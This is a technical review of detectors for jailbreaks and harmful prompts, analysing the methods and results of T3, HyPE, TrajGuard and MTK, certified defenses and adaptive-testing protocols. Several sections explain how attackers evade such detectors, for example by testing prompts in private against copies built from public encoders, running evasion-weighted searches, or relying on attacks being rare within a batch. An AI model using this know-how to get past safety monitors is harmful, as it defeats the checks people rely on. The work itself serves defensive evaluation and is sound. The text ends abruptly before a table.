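If a detector stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of getting through at least once, so the detector stops only 36% of such attackers.

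| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 50% chance | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 693 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. Resubmitting one prompt to a detector with no randomness breaks this assumption, because the score is the same each time. Averaging p over different tasks also breaks it. If p is 5% because one harmful task in 20 always succeeds and the other 19 never do, an attacker who picks a task at random and tries it 20 times still has only a 5% chance of succeeding. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, since an attacker who learns from each answer does better on later attempts.

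Published results suggest that repeating an attack makes it more likely to succeed, but that attempts are not fully independent. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks on AI agents and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, the rate would have reached 82% after two. If the institute made more than two attempts, some attacks probably kept failing. These figures measure how often attacks took over an agent, which is different from evading a detector.

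The calculation also assumes that a flagged attempt has no consequences for the attacker. An attacker who loses an account at the first flag has far fewer tries, which is one argument for monitoring queries in batches. Such monitoring does not help against someone who has the weights and can test attempts in private.

### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

For adversarial examples, a well-studied class of attacks, building a robust detector is nearly as hard as making the model itself robust, even though the detector only has to notice that something is wrong. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a robust detector for such changes can be turned into a robust classifier.

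Take a system that either labels an image or rejects it. Tramèr counts it as robust on an image x, up to distance ε, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Now suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. A classifier with no option to reject can recover the right label as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
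2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and use the label it gives that image.

The search always finds an image that the system accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system does not reject x. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so the image is within ε of x. The system is robust up to distance ε, so any label it gives that image must be correct.

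Robust detection at distance ε therefore implies robust classification at distance ε/2. Tramèr also proved the converse by building a detector that rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a message repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group but can correct only one.

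The construction is impractical because searching every image within ε/2 is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem does not rule out a fast robust detector where no fast robust classifier exists. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. If that is right, a very robust detector would be nearly as surprising as a very robust classifier, though this is a judgment about the state of the field and not part of the proof.

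Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One claim was 75% robust accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already examined ten detectors and found that properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

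The proof only partly applies to language. One can treat an LLM and its detector as a single system that either behaves correctly or blocks the input, and measure distance as the number of words changed. This is a valid distance metric, so the argument still works. But the assumption that nearby inputs deserve the same treatment fails. "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" differ by one word, and no system can meet Tramèr's definition for both at that distance, because it would have to answer the second request as harmless and also block it as a possible disguise of the first.

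Counting changed words also misses most of what an attacker can do, since a request can keep its meaning with every word replaced. Measuring distance in meaning could capture such rewrites, but a useful measure would have to obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two texts cannot exceed the total distance through a third. A yes-or-no judgment that two texts mean the same thing doesn't meet this requirement, because a chain of acceptable paraphrases can end far from where it began. The theorem is therefore best used to check whether claims about safety detectors are plausible. If a simple statistical test on a model's activations appears to stop every variant of an attack, a weak attack is a more likely explanation than a robust detector.

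### What a guarantee covers

Testing can only show that the attacks someone tried did not work. A certified detector comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can push its score past a stated limit. Such detectors exist for out-of-distribution images.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses an image classifier's confidence as the detection score. An image that belongs to none of the classifier's categories should get low confidence, and the attacker tries to raise it by changing each pixel slightly. The paper uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and computes the range of every later value in the network. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 and each can change by up to 0.01, its value can be at most 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73 and at least 2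 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the confidence the attacker can produce with such changes.

In one case, the classifier had ten categories, none of them apes, and the image showed a chimpanzee. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not raise the confidence in any category to 22.7%. The confidence in the top category is always at least 10%, its value when all ten are rated equally likely.

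Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the guarantee into a small separate network that estimates the probability q that an image is in-distribution. The combined system trusts the main classifier in proportion to q and otherwise spreads its confidence evenly over the K categories. If q* is the upper limit on q within the allowed changes, the confidence in any category is at most

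((K − 1)/K) q* + 1/K.

With ten categories and q* = 0.2, the limit is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The main classifier can have any design, because the proof doesn't rely on any of its properties.

The next table gives AUROC for a classifier of nine kinds of animal. Outlier exposure is a standard method that trains a classifier to be unsure about unrelated images. "Attacked" means that Meinke and colleagues changed each out-of-distribution image by up to 0.01 per pixel to make the classifier more confident about it. "Guaranteed" is a lower bound on the AUROC under any such changes.

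| Out-of-distribution images | Outlier exposure, unchanged | Outlier exposure, attacked | Certified, unchanged | Certified, attacked | Certified, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |
| Cars | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.662 | 0.657 |

Outlier exposure is almost perfect without an attack, but under attack it ranks nearly every altered image as more normal than the real animals. The certified detector keeps some ability to separate them. Its guaranteed performance is also very close to its measured performance under attack, so the guarantee is close to the true worst case.

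Even so, the guarantee is weak for security purposes. An AUROC of 0.674 is much closer to guessing than to a usable detector. Meinke and colleagues report that no existing method, including theirs, could give a useful bound on errors at a fixed threshold. The guaranteed AUROC also averages over preselected images, while a real attacker may choose the starting image. Meinke and colleagues point out that a single out-of-distribution image with high confidence would bring a worst case over all images close to zero. The guarantee also depends on how closely the out-of-distribution images resemble the benign data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and tested on handwritten letters, AUROC was 0.990 on unchanged images but the guaranteed figure was 0.033, though this test allowed larger changes.

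Both methods train on a large set of unrelated images as examples of what to reject, so neither is strictly benign-only. These images are not attacks, but they provide information about what lies outside the benign data.

Certificates for text have to define a small change differently. Kumar and colleagues argue that small or imperceptible changes are the wrong model for jailbreaks, since an attacker doesn't need to hide them from a human reader. Their method, erase-and-check, covers attacks that add up to d tokens (word pieces) to the end of a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens from the end one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any version. One version must be the original request, so if the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the method will flag the prompt whatever the attacker added within that limit. With Llama 2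 as the filter and d = 20, the method certifiably caught 92% of harmful prompts and passed 97% of safe ones.

This proof depends on a filter that already flags plainly worded harmful requests. A detector trained only on benign data would have to do that and also pass every shortened version of a benign prompt, many of which stop mid-sentence. If the extra tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions to check grows exponentially with d.

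The guarantee does not cover free rewording, because deletion can recover the original request only when the attacker has simply added text to it. SmoothLLM, another certified defense, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Its proof assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice and replaces it with the assumption that the jailbreak fails with at least a given probability. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that such certificates offer no protection when the harm comes from the meaning of the whole prompt.

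### What a fair adaptive test contains

Without a guarantee that covers rewording, a developer has to rely on testing. Carlini and colleagues say a test should begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacks have to target the complete system. For a safety detector, the attacker must therefore know the objective and the weights and search for inputs that meet both conditions at once. Running a standard jailbreak collection through the detector is not enough, and neither is an attack that optimizes only against the underlying model.

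A developer should fix the detection threshold on benign data before the attack begins, then measure the false positive rate on fresh benign traffic. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a full curve of error rates across thresholds for defenses that reject inputs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for monitors that check an agent's actions. Under this protocol, the attacker knows the monitor's policy, and the tester reports missed attacks, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and the monitor's overhead.

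An attack may fail because it was badly designed, so the tester has to check the attack as well as the detector. More attempts or looser limits should produce more successes, and an attack with no limits should eventually succeed every time. An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is flawed. Carlini and colleagues also suggest running the attack on a deliberately broken model to confirm that it works there. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test to identify attacks too weak to support a claim of robustness. Passing all these checks does not prove that the detector is robust, and Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their checklist as sufficient.

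Testers should also report the number of attempts. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once 46% of the time. The 3% bound applies only to the kinds of attack the testers ran.

Tests designed for an earlier system can mislead in the same way as static tests. In January 2025, NIST reported that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When NIST developed new attacks for that model, they succeeded far more often.

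In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. None of the 12 was described as a detector trained only on benign data. Three of the four filter models were trained on benign prompts mixed with known attacks, and the fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The result is strong evidence against trusting static tests, but it does not measure how much benign-only training helps or hurts.

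## Flagging prompts that differ from ordinary text

Perplexity filters were an early way to catch unusual prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The developer measures the perplexity of benign prompts and sets the threshold above most of them, so the filter needs no attack data. Jain and colleagues studied such filters in 2023.

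Suppose a 40-token request has an average surprise (−log p) of 3 per token, and an attacker adds 20 random tokens with an average surprise of 9. The overall average rises from 3 to 5, and the perplexity from 20 to 148. If the request is 400 tokens long, the same addition raises the perplexity only to about 27, so a filter should also score short stretches of a long prompt. Scoring short stretches doesn't help against fluent text, such as "How do I build a bomb?" or a natural-looking jailbreak, because fluent text is easy to predict.

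### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

Trust The Typical (T3), published in February 2026, compares what prompts mean instead of how predictable their words are. Ganguly and colleagues start from the claim that ordinary requests occupy a concentrated region of meaning and that attacks have to leave it. T3 computes its score in four steps:

1. Three sentence encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each turn the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. T3 scales every embedding to length 1.
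2. T3 draws a ball around each safe reference prompt, just large enough to reach that prompt's k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts.
3. For each encoder, T3 computes the four features in the table below, which gives 12 numbers per prompt.
4. A Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM, fitted to the 12 numbers of safe prompts, turns those of the new prompt into an anomaly score.

| Feature | Value for a new prompt |
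|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside a ball around the new prompt that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch |
| Coverage | 1 if the ball around the new prompt contains at least one reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

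To find out which values are normal, Ganguly and colleagues split the safe prompts in half, use one half as the reference set and compute the features of the other.

For example, suppose meanings lie on a line, k is 1, and the reference prompts are at 0, 1, 2 and 4. Their balls have radii of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The test batch contains a harmless prompt at 1.5 and two attacks at 9 and 9.5. The harmless prompt lies inside two of the four reference balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 0.5. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is 7.5 away, and a ball of that radius contains all four reference prompts, so its recall and coverage are both 1. The attack at 9 gets 0 on all four features because no reference ball contains it and its own ball reaches only the other attack.

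### Results from near-perfect to near-chance

T3 separates offensive posts from ordinary requests almost perfectly, but does much worse on several sets of harmful requests. These are the results of the one-class SVM version:

| Benchmark | Content | AUROC | Reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive posts | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech and offensive posts | 0.991 | 3.5% |
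| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench | Plainly harmful requests | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Jailbreak benchmark | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful requests | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest | Unsafe prompts worded much like safe ones | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The percentages in the last column may not be false positive rates. Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts. But in a test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but no whole number of safe ones. In another test, with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts, they report 22.17% for the Gaussian mixture, which matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but again no whole number of safe ones.

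The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 missed when it flagged 5% of safe ones. If so, the SVM version missed 2% of OffensEval, 45% of JailbreakBench, 59% of HarmBench and 88% of XSTest. This reading does not change the ranking of the benchmarks or the AUROC figures.

T3 beats most of its competitors on offensive text, including DuoGuard, a guardrail model trained on labelled harmful text. DuoGuard had an AUROC of 0.827 and a reported FPR@95 of 75.2% on OffensEval. But on prompts that resemble ordinary requests, DuoGuard's AUROC was far higher than T3's, at 0.842 on XSTest and 0.853 on BeaverTails.

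The choice of model within T3 also matters. The Gaussian mixture did better than the SVM on XSTest (0.679 against 0.580) but worse on JailbreakBench (0.759 against 0.862), and a developer with only safe prompts cannot tell which will do better. The choice of encoder matters even more. When Ganguly and colleagues tested a larger encoder, with 4 billion parameters, the SVM's reported FPR@95 on OffensEval was 41%, compared with 2% in the main results, although they write that T3 stayed strong with different encoders.

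### Harmful, or only from a different dataset

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts come from the benchmark and the safe prompts come from Ganguly and colleagues' collection, so a detector can succeed by recognizing the source. Fomin suspected that probes trained on attacks used the same shortcut. For example, OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe collection consists mostly of instructions to an assistant, so a detector that could only tell a post from an instruction would also score close to 1.

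T3's theory does not rule this out. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with enough data, average coverage is lower when the test prompts follow a different distribution from the safe ones. This holds for any difference in distribution, including one in topic or style.

Medical images give a clear example of a detector that recognizes where data came from. *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the image detector on which T3 is based and used it to compare two public collections of MRI scans. The SVM version separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, though neither collection was harmful or abnormal. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to batch effects, small differences in how each study acquires its scans. But the method does not detect every change of source. Its AUROC was only 0.593 on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that other researchers collected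 to match the original ImageNet.

The same problem affects T3's most impressive claims about generalization. On prompts that violate policies about computer code, the SVM version had an AUROC of 0.995 without any training on code. But the safe prompts in that test were general-purpose, so the result does not show whether T3 would allow a harmless request about code.

Across 14 languages, AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, which Ganguly and colleagues interpret as evidence that harmful content looks similar in every language. A detector could get the same result by flagging every prompt from that benchmark. Ruling this out would require testing harmless prompts from the same source in each language.

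WildGuardMix labels whether each prompt is harmful and whether its style is adversarial, so it could have allowed a better comparison. But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as an attack if either label applied, so flagging a harmless prompt with an adversarial style counted as a success. They again took the safe prompts from their own collection. The SVM's AUROC was 0.888.

Two of T3's tests come closer to holding the data source constant, and their results conflict. One uses OR-Bench, which contains both safe prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake and toxic prompts. T3's SVM version, fitted on 3,500 of the safe prompts, had an AUROC of 0.934. This is the best evidence that T3 can detect more than a change of dataset, although the safe and toxic prompts may still differ in style. The result also required benign training data on the same kinds of sensitive topics that the test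 covered.

The other test uses HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which people compared pairs of model responses. T3 learned from the preferred responses and had to flag the rejected ones. Its AUROC was about 0.5, and no other method did significantly better than chance.

Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because the supposedly safe responses contain a lot of profanity and the paired responses are nearly identical in embedding space. This explanation is reasonable, and a rejected response is not always harmful. The test is therefore too hard to show that T3 relies only on style, but it does show that T3 has no basis for flagging harmful text when the "safe" examples already include it. The dataset may also have affected the main results, because an appendix, though not the main text, lists HH-RLHF among the sources of safe prompts.

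### A score that depends on other people's prompts

T3's recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the test batch. In the example on a line, the attack at 9 had a recall of 0 because another attack was close by, at 9.5. Without that other attack, the nearest neighbour of the attack at 9 in the batch is the harmless prompt at 1.5. The ball around the attack at 9 then has a radius of 7.5 and contains the reference prompts at 2 and 4, so its recall rises to 0.5 and its coverage to 1.

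When a batch contains only one attack, recall and coverage computed with any one encoder cannot distinguish it from a benign prompt. Suppose the other n − 1 prompts in the batch are benign and come from the same distribution as the reference prompts. However strange the attack is, its distances to those prompts follow the same distribution as its distances to the reference prompts. A ball centred on the attack and reaching its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch therefore contains, on average, a share k/n of the reference prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average is the same for a benign prompt. The rest of the share's distribution is also the same.

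The effect changes gradually with the share of attacks in the batch. Consider a region of meaning where the density of attacks is 50 times the density of benign prompts. If half of a large batch is attacks, the recall of an attack in this region is about 1/51 of the recall of a benign prompt elsewhere. If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the recall of an attack is about 95% of the benign prompt's, and the feature hardly separates attacks from benign prompts.

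These features contribute a great deal to T3's results. Ganguly and colleagues tested a version with only precision and density, which do not depend on the batch, on four benchmarks:

| Version of T3 | AUROC | Reported FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Recall and coverage only | 0.985 to 0.999 | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Precision and density only | 0.949 to 0.967 | 21% to 35% |

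The full version of T3 does better in this comparison than in the main results, where its FPR@95 on RealToxicityPrompts was 16.7%, so the setups must differ. Comparing the versions is still informative. Where attacks are rare, T3 would probably perform more like the version with only precision and density. The benchmarks named in the comparison cover toxic text and multilingual harms, so there are no corresponding figures for JailbreakBench or HarmBench.

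Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge in the Forte paper that recall and coverage make the method a two-sample test, which compares one group of inputs with another. They say this is usually not a problem in production because the inputs are a mixture of normal and abnormal ones. Their slides for T3 also show the features tested on a mixture. But a mixture with one attack in a thousand inputs is very different from a benchmark with thousands of harmful prompts.

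Batch size also matters because the normal value of recall is k/n, which rises as the batch shrinks. For a speed test, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 on 1,000 safe prompts, then used it to check an LLM's output during generation, in batches of 32 requests. If the safe prompts were split into two halves of 500, normal recall would be about 16 times higher in a batch of 32 than during fitting, unless the software corrects for this. T3 slowed generation by only 1.5% to 6%, but the test did not measure detection.

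### Attacks do not have to look unusual

Ganguly and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that jailbreaks and prompt injections are out-of-distribution by definition because they must deviate from natural language. When they also ran simpler detectors on the same kind of embeddings, Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), with an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.23 on XSTest and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct.

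An AUROC of 0.22 means a random harmful request looked more typical than a random safe prompt 78% of the time. Likelihood failed the same way on the photographs of house numbers. Safe prompts cover a wide range of topics and lengths, and a short, grammatical request for something dangerous can easily fall in the middle of that range.

T3 may have reached 0.958 on AdvBench, where a plain distance did so badly, partly because AdvBench requests resemble one another. Each request would then have close neighbours in the test batch and therefore low recall. If so, T3 was partly detecting that many similar requests had arrived together, and it would lose this advantage against a single request.

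T3's strongest result on disguised attacks is on HILL, a jailbreak method that rewords harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a learner. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 on 1,250 safe prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions, and tested it on 250 more safe Dolly prompts and 46 HILL prompts. AUROC was 0.980 with the Gaussian mixture and 0.978 with the SVM. T3 therefore distinguished safe prompts from attacks that read like educational questions, which a perplexity filter would probably miss.

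However, the test did not include harmless questions in the same learner's style, so T3 may have been detecting the style rather than the harm. The 46 prompts also came from one method and made up 16% of the test prompts, which could have helped the two features that depend on the batch. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that HILL prompts express harmful intent in atypical ways, but did not test this explanation.

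HILL's inventors designed it to exploit the helpfulness of LLMs, although Ganguly and colleagues describe it as specifically crafted to evade out-of-distribution detection. Nobody tuned the 46 prompts against T3, and Ganguly and colleagues report no test, in the main text or the appendices, with an attacker who knew about T3 or adjusted to its answers. This is a serious gap because T3's encoders and most of its safe prompts are public, so an attacker could build a close copy and test prompts on it in private.

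Tint reports in *PROOD* that existing OOD methods often struggle with prompts that are obfuscated, context-dependent or superficially benign. PROOD therefore examines the model's response together with the prompt. This seems sensible, since an attacker can disguise the purpose of a question more easily than the content of a useful answer.

### HyPE and the encoder behind it

A detector can also rely on an encoder that already separates harmful text from harmless text. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Hyperbolic Prompt Espial (HyPE), which checks text prompts for vision-language models. These models connect text with images and support tasks such as image generation and search. The harmful prompts are mostly requests for sexual or violent pictures.

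HyPE works in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the center. This suits hierarchies, with a few general concepts near the center and many specific ones farther out. In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) trained HyPE's encoder, HySAC, to place safe content near the center and unsafe content farther away.

HyPE flags a prompt if its distance d from the center exceeds a radius R. If v is the embedding without its first coordinate and K sets the curvature of the space, then

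d = (1/√K) arccosh(√(1 + K‖v‖²)).

The distance depends only on ‖v‖, the length of v, so HyPE ignores the direction of the embedding. Its one trained parameter is R, chosen to minimize

½R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

over n benign prompts. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share of training prompts outside the boundary is νR at the optimum. With the chosen ν of 0.0325, a radius of 1 would leave 3.25% of them outside.

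HyPE depends on harmful data in two ways, although Maljkovic and colleagues say that they trained it only on benign prompts, from a dataset called ViSU. Their description is true of R. But Poppi and colleagues trained the encoder on safe and unsafe pairs of images and texts that cover 20 categories of harm, and Maljkovic and colleagues then chose ν by measuring performance on validation data that included harmful prompts. HyPE is therefore much further from benign-only training than T3 is.

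A comparison with an ordinary encoder suggests that most of the detector's performance comes from HySAC. Maljkovic and colleagues fitted a standard support vector data description to embeddings from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. They report a precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) of 0.08, a recall (here, the same as TPR) of 0.96 and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.66. These numbers are inconsistent, because that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.15. If the recall and F1 are correct, precision was about 0.50. With equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts, the detector would then have flagged nearly everything.

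HyPE had a precision and recall of 0.98 on English prompts from ViSU. The next table also gives the implied false positive rate, calculated as recall × (1 − precision)/precision, assuming equal numbers of safe and harmful prompts in the test set.

| Test set | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU, English | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2% |
| MMA, harmful prompts and safe rewrites | 0.98 | 0.92 | 2% |
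| SneakyPrompt, harmful prompts and safe rewrites | 0.68 | 0.93 | 44% |
| ViSU, translated into Spanish | 0.73 | 0.90 | 33% |
| ViSU, translated into French | 0.75 | 0.87 | 29% |
| ViSU, translated into Italian | 0.78 | 0.84 | 24% |

The translated sets include harmless prompts in each language, which T3's multilingual test lacked. HyPE still caught most of the harmful prompts, but it also flagged a quarter to a third of the harmless ones, compared with 2% in English. On SneakyPrompt, it flagged almost half of the harmless rewrites, such as one about a woman in red lingerie dancing. HyPE passed 99% of ordinary image captions from the COCO dataset, so its false positive rate depends heavily on how close the harmless text comes to sensitive subjects. It also missed 34% of the violent and sexual prompts in a set called I2P*.

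Unlike Ganguly and colleagues, Maljkovic and colleagues tested their detector, HyPE, against adaptive attackers. One attack used the detector's answers to help paraphrase prompts. HyPE was the most robust of the five detectors tested against it, and three of the others caught none of the altered prompts. But HyPE's recall on ViSU still fell from 0.98 to 0.67 under the attack's milder setting and 0.58 under its stronger one.

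For the other attack, Maljkovic and colleagues assumed full access to the encoder and the boundary. The attack searched for prompts that stayed close in meaning to a harmful target and also fell inside the benign region. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the search cared about evasion. They ran it on 1,000 ViSU prompts:

| Weight on evasion | Share of prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
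| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 12% |

Maljkovic and colleagues argue that HyPE remains robust because prompts that evade it lose most or all of their harmful meaning. Their sample prompts and images support this, but they do not report how many of these prompts still produced harmful images, so the evasion success rate is unknown. At the highest weight, 88% of prompts passed the detector. If a tenth of those still produced harmful images, the evasion success rate would be 8.8%, and an attacker with 20 independent tries would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. The search also ran for only 10 rounds, so a longer one might find prompts that keep more of their meaning.

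## Flagging jailbreaks from a model's internal activity

T3 and HyPE process prompts with encoders separate from the model they protect. A developer who runs the model can instead use its activations, which the model computes anyway. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a detector of this kind, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). They built it without jailbreak examples and tested it against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

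### Why activations might reveal more than text

A jailbreak works only if the model recovers enough of the request's meaning to answer it. The model's activations must therefore represent that meaning, even when an attacker translates the request into Zulu or hides it in a story.

A model's activations may indicate that a request is harmful even when the model complies. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction in activation space, and *HARC* (2026) compares the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The two directions separate in certain layers, and the same structure appears in five model families. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal without removing the signal of harm, and a detector might find that signal before the model answers. This is still a hypothesis, and it concerns only some successful jailbreaks.

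Reading the signal reliably is harder. Wang and colleagues' probes failed on new datasets, and performance also depends on where the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets left out of training, average AUROC rose by 3.8 points (on a 100-point scale) on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. Asking the model to sort inputs into two meaningless classes, A and B, helped about as much. These probes were trained on attacks as well as benign inputs, and David and Fomin do not claim that they detect harmfulness itself.

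Checking activations at the end of the prompt may also be too early. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted one Gaussian to the activations of 8,000 benign instructions and another to those of 10,000 plainly malicious ones. They scored each activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the benign group minus its distance from the malicious group. At the end of the prompt, jailbreaks often scored like benign requests. Their activations then drifted toward the malicious group as the model wrote its answer, almost at once in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 steps in Llama-2-7B.

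TrajGuard therefore monitors the answer. When a running average of the score stays high for three consecutive steps, TrajGuard pauses the model and asks the model whether the text so far is unsafe. Its average defense rate against 12 existing attacks was 95%, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. This was a static test. TrajGuard also uses some jailbreak data, because Liu and colleagues chose which layers to monitor by how clearly jailbreak activations stood out in them.

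### How MTK scores a prompt

MTK makes its decision before the model answers. It looks at every layer instead of the last one, on the theory that a jailbreak resembles a harmful request in some layers and an acceptable one in others. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer runs 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts through the model and stores the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer.
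2. For a new prompt, MTK sorts all 1,600 references at each layer by their distance from it.
3. At each layer, MTK averages the ranks of the 10 nearest benign references. The list of averages, one per layer, is the prompt's trajectory.
4. An isolation forest, fitted only to the trajectories of benign prompts, turns the new trajectory into an anomaly score. The developer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of benign prompts, such as 95%, will pass.

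If the 10 nearest references are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and average 5.5, the lowest possible value. If 10 malicious references are closer than any benign one, the average rank is at least 15.5.

To see why the intermediate layers matter, suppose every layer's activations lie on a line, with benign references at 1, 2 and 3 and malicious ones at 6, 7 and 8. The detector averages the ranks of the two nearest benign references.

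| Prompt | Position in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 2.2, 1.4, 2.8 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Harmless question with alarming words | 4.7, 2.4, 2.1 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Jailbreak | 4.8, 7.2, 3.4 | 3, 4.5, 1.5 |

In layer 2, the jailbreak is at 7.2, closer to all three malicious references than to any benign one, so its two nearest benign references rank fourth and fifth among its neighbors. By layer 3 it is back among the benign prompts, and a detector that used only that layer could not distinguish it from the ordinary question.

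A harmless question with alarming words passes only if the isolation forest's training data includes similar benign trajectories. Zhang and colleagues therefore took 200 of the 800 benign references from the safe prompts in OR-Bench, keeping only prompts that the protected model answers.

MTK's isolation forest trains only on benign trajectories, but the method depends on harmful data more than its description suggests. Without the malicious references, the 10 nearest benign references would always have ranks 1 to 10, so every prompt would score 5.5 at every layer. Scores differ between prompts only because the reference set includes harmful requests.

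For the same reason, MTK does not flag a prompt just for being unusual. In the example, a prompt at −100 is far from everything, but its nearest references are benign, so its trajectory is the same as the ordinary question's. A Mahalanobis detector would flag this prompt. MTK detects resemblance to known kinds of harmful request, so it could miss a jailbreak for a new kind of harm.

### Results on known jailbreaks

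Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four models and ten attack methods, with 500 jailbreaks and 500 benign prompts for each attack. MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 model-attack combinations. Its mean AUROC was about 0.94. The table compares it with SelfDefend, which asks a second LLM to judge the prompt, and HiddenDetect, which measures how closely activations match a refusal direction.

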